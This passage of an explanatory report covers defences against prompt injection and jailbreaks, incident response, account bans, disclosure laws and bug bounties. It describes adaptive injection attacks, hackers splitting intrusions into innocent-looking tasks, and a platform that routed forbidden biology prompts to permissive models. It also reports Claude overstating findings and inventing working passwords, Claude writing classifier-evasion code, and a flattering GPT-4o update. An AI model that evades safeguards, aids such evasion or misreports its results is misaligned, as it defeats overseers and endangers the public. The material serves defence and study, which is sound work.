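Ma and colleagues tested ten defences from both families against an adaptive attack. In each of six rounds, a language model writes a new planted text based on which earlier ones worked. Its only feedback is whether each text succeeded, and it has no information about which defence is in place. The table shows the results on GPT-4o mini, an older model that is fairly easy to fool. With no defence, the attack succeeded 52.4% of the time.

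| Defence | How it protects | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | Rewrites tool results | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections in tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detects injections in tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Plans from the user's request, plus a model that looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Progent, which limits the tools available for each task, let 7.7% of the adaptive attacks through. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. It tracks where data came from, so rewording an attack doesn't help as long as CaMeL's policies are correct. Defences that limit actions did better in these tests, and the tests probably understate their advantage, because the attacker knew less and made far fewer attempts than the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study.

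Neither family has a clear lead on usefulness. CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. But PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced it by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE, a system that accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user, lowered it by at most seven points. Ma and some of the same colleagues designed ROPE, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

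A small detector is cheap to run and easy to add to a finished product. A deployer who adopts CaMeL has to rebuild the agent, pay for a planner and a reader, and write rules for every tool. The AgentDojo version needed 28 action policies and output labels for 46 functions. Some newer guardrails aim for something between the two. *CausalArmor* (2026), which examines what caused the agent to choose an action, reports task completion and response times close to those of an undefended agent, based on its designers' own tests.

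An attack's success depends as much on the user's request as on the defence. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" lets the file determine the amount and the recipient, and "do all the tasks on my to-do list at this web address" lets the page determine everything. With the PIGuard detector in place, an adaptive attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open. A malicious entry on a to-do list looks like any other entry, so a detector has nothing unusual to find.

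DRIFT, Progent and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. With open-ended requests, DRIFT and Progent often did this by allowing only tools that read data, so an agent asked to carry out a to-do list could read the list but not act on it. A user who wants the list done has to name the actions, approve them one by one, or prevent anyone else from editing the page that contains the list.

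## What should be done once an attack has been found?

Filters and restricted tools will sometimes fail, so a provider or deployer has to plan its response. The usual sequence for a software incident is to confirm the attack, contain it, preserve the evidence, repair the fault, notify those affected and review what happened. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards consortium OASIS Open, adapts this sequence to AI systems in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) argues that ordinary incident plans were not designed for software that acts with increasing independence.

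### Confirming the attack

In the airline's refund case, an engineer might suspect that the hidden instructions in the hotel review caused the refund. A language model may respond differently to the same input each time, so the fault is usually harder to reproduce than in an ordinary program. If the review triggers a refund in 20% of runs, there is a 51% chance that none of three test runs will produce one. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

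CoSAI recommends preserving the model's raw output, along with the standing instructions, the user's prompt and the settings, because investigators may be unable to reproduce the output later. They also need to establish which data and tools the attacker reached. CoSAI's sample division of duties makes one person, the incident commander, accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline. Without a named decision-maker, the refunds might continue while managers discuss who may switch off the assistant.

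### Containing it without losing the evidence

Disabling the refund tool, rather than shutting down the whole assistant, would stop the airline's loss and still let passengers look up their bookings. Other attacks call for other limited measures, such as revoking a stolen key, slowing one account's requests or blocking a particular prompt.

The right response depends on how the attack arrived. In CoSAI's sample plan for prompt injection, the operator suspends the session if the malicious text came from the user, and filters or removes retrieved documents if it came from a web page. If somebody changed the agent's own configuration, the operator takes the agent offline. If the agent has long-term memory, the operator also has to delete any planted instruction or reset the memory, because the instruction can remain there after the operator closes the attacker's account.

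Resetting the memory can also destroy the only record of what the attacker planted. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, including of the model's weights and the database it retrieves documents from. However, the attack may continue while the copies are being made. The airline could reasonably disable the refund tool first, since this leaves the evidence intact, and then copy the memory before clearing it. It should also check whether the attacker's messages have been added to data collected for future training.

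### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The sustained activity, which peaked at several actions a second, eventually triggered detection.

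Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it considered this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It could not rely on Claude's reports to confirm them, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

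Banning accounts one at a time warns the operators that they are being investigated, and they may move to accounts the provider has not found. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on the responsible team's methods, lists attribution before disruption. But intrusions were in progress, and waiting to finish the investigation would have left the victims exposed, so the early bans seem justified.

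Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran undetected. The company did not name the victims or publish the evidence for its attribution. It also gave no network addresses or other technical traces that other companies could use to search for the group. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but only someone with access to Anthropic's logs could check this.

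### A blocked grant application in 2026

The second investigation began after Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request, in May 2026, for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. The application named civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

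Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models from regions the company does not serve. The platform sent their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Its developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and false accounts. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

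Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. At that point, the scientists were also still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

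The platform also became better at avoiding Anthropic's filters. Its developers added a test that failed if a forbidden biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers described as a remedy for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit documents about the virus research, which now described the changes as a loss of biological function. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

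Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It also does not say how long the platform had operated. Outsiders therefore cannot check the military connection or judge how dangerous the research was. The account of the operator's return is more credible than most company claims because it reflects badly on Anthropic's response.

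### What account bans achieve

A ban is useful even if the banned operator returns, but its value depends on how quickly the provider detects each new account. If detection takes T days and the operator needs R days to return, the operator is active for T ÷ (T + R) of the time. If detection takes 30 days and returning takes three, that share is 91%. Detecting each account after two days would reduce it to 40%.

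Other cases in Anthropic's September report show how easily operators can replace accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba copying campaign, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. A ban also cannot undo finished work. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed his account.

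Anthropic reported about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but this doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrongful, because many fraudsters have no reason to appeal, some honest users don't bother, and Anthropic decides the appeals itself. An independent review of a random sample of bans would give a better estimate.

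Some bans affect people who have done little wrong. One reseller relay that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and banning the relay cuts off all of them. If an attacker is using a stolen key, closing the account punishes the victim. Revoking the key instead stops the thief and lets the owner continue with a new one. If the evidence is weak and no serious harm is imminent, a provider could restrict an account and ask for an explanation before closing it.

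### Repairing a fault without a line of code

A programmer can often fix an ordinary security flaw by changing a few lines of code and then test that the flaw has gone, but a jailbreak usually can't be traced to particular lines because the behaviour results from the model's weights as a whole. The provider can instead retrain the model, change its standing instructions, add a filter or remove a tool. For the airline, the most dependable fix is to limit refunds in the booking system itself.

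Retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the attack. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. No attacker was involved, but the company's usual tests had failed to stop a harmful side effect. A provider that retrains in a hurry to block a jailbreak runs the same kind of risk with less time for testing.

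Returning to an earlier version restores that version's weaknesses too. Suppose version 7 of a model resists a jailbreak that defeated version 6, but is newly vulnerable to hidden instructions. Going back to version 6 removes that vulnerability but lets the jailbreak work again. The provider can keep its newest text filters in front of the older model, but a probe has to match the version it monitors.

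Any stored copy used to restore a system must also be clean. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker who used stolen keys to run Claude planted malicious material in a victim's website backups, so restoring them would have infected the site again. An agent's saved memory or document database could contain a planted instruction in the same way.

CoSAI recommends that, after a repair, the provider try to reproduce the attack, bring in testers to attack the system, and restore the service in stages with closer monitoring. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that the repair works. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate of that attack is probably below 1%, but a reworded version may still succeed. The provider also has to retest ordinary tasks, since the repair may also block honest passengers' refunds.

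### Patching a filter from a few examples

Updating a separate filter is usually faster than retraining the main model. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues studied how well a defence could adapt after seeing only a few successful jailbreaks. For each of six jailbreak strategies, a language model wrote many prompts similar to the observed examples, a step the researchers called proliferation. Five defences then used this larger collection, with methods ranging from simple text patterns to further training of a guard model that classifies prompts as safe or harmful.

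The trained guard worked best. Given one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, and that of unseen variants of those strategies more than 15-fold. If an attack originally worked 24% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would leave a success rate of 0.1%, and a 15-fold reduction would leave 1.6%. The results depended heavily on the number of generated examples and the quality of the model that generated them.

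The unseen attacks were related to the observed ones, so the study does not show that the guard would stop a wholly new method. A persistent attacker would also study the updated guard and adapt to it, which the attackers in the study did not do. Most importantly, the provider has to observe an attack before it can generate variants of it. If the only person using a jailbreak is a careful criminal on a service with zero retention, the provider may never obtain an example.

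Providers now use similar methods before outsiders attack. In December 2025 OpenAI said it protects the agent in its Atlas browser by using an automated attacker to search for new prompt injections, then training the agent against those that work and adjusting the surrounding safeguards. The time needed for a fix varies with the fault. In 2025 OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from the US government's AI testing centre, while Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak.

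Anthropic also builds detectors from the habits of people it has banned. The Bangladeshi operator's program always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. A detector for this distinctive pattern can catch him if he reuses the program on a new account, but he can evade it by changing the numbers.

### Notifying victims and other companies

An attack on a model may harm people who are not the provider's customers. The organisations that GTG-1002 targeted might have had no relationship with Anthropic, even though Anthropic had evidence of the intrusions. A provider therefore needs a way to contact strangers quickly, and a deployer should know which provider to call. CoSAI recommends assigning these responsibilities by contract in advance.

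The US agency CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them. It explains what protections apply to the information and what the agency does with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* notes that the playbook uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share information.

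Companies also exchange information directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing Incident Reporting and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks* lists three subjects for its members to share information about: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. The forum plays no part in mandatory reporting.

Some evidence suggests that this exchange works. OpenAI told Anthropic that a previously banned actor had returned to its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. In another case, a French advertising company ran about 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic published a technical identifier that the sites shared. Other investigators can use such an identifier to connect sites that appear independent.

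Companies have to remove personal data from prompts before sharing them, and CoSAI notes that this extra work discourages them from sharing threat information. Publishing the full text of a working jailbreak helps copycats, so a provider may share it privately first and publish only a description.

### When the law requires a report

Three laws create specific duties for companies that develop the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, use a threshold of 10²⁶.

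| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
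| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer learns of it or has good reason to believe it happened |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for a first report. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies report to the AI Office in the EU, the Office of Emergency Services in California and a new office within the financial regulator in New York.

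Most of these duties begin only after serious harm. A universal jailbreak that a researcher reports privately would normally trigger none of them, however dangerous it might become. California's definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. On the published facts, neither the espionage campaign nor the blocked virus research would qualify, though the EU code might cover an espionage campaign like GTG-1002 as a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic disclosed both cases voluntarily, and another company could probably have kept much of this information private.

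Other laws may apply to the same incident. If the airline's assistant reveals passengers' personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires a report within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. All 50 US states also have their own rules for data breaches. Some deadlines begin when the company becomes aware of the incident, so an operator has to involve lawyers while engineers are still working out what happened.

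### Reviewing the response and rewarding reports

CoSAI recommends a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident. The reviewers should determine whether the cause was a design flaw, a badly implemented control, an operating mistake or a new attack method. In the airline's case, they should look beyond the hotel review to the main problem, which is that an agent that reads strangers' text could issue refunds without an independent check. Each repair needs a named owner and a deadline. CoSAI also suggests that staff practise their response in quarterly exercises.

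Outsiders discover many weaknesses by searching for them. When OpenAI started its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying they were not discrete bugs it could fix directly. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of their safeguards against biological weapons. That may not be generous, because a criminal buyer might pay more than the bounty. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model would cost more than $14,000, but this did not include the risk of finding nothing.

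Disclosing an attack on a model is harder than disclosing a flaw in ordinary software because one method may work on several companies' models. The trick that exposed encrypted reasoning worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a report to only one of them would have left the other two vulnerable. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected provider. Disclosure is harder still when a jailbreak also works on a model with public weights, because nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded.
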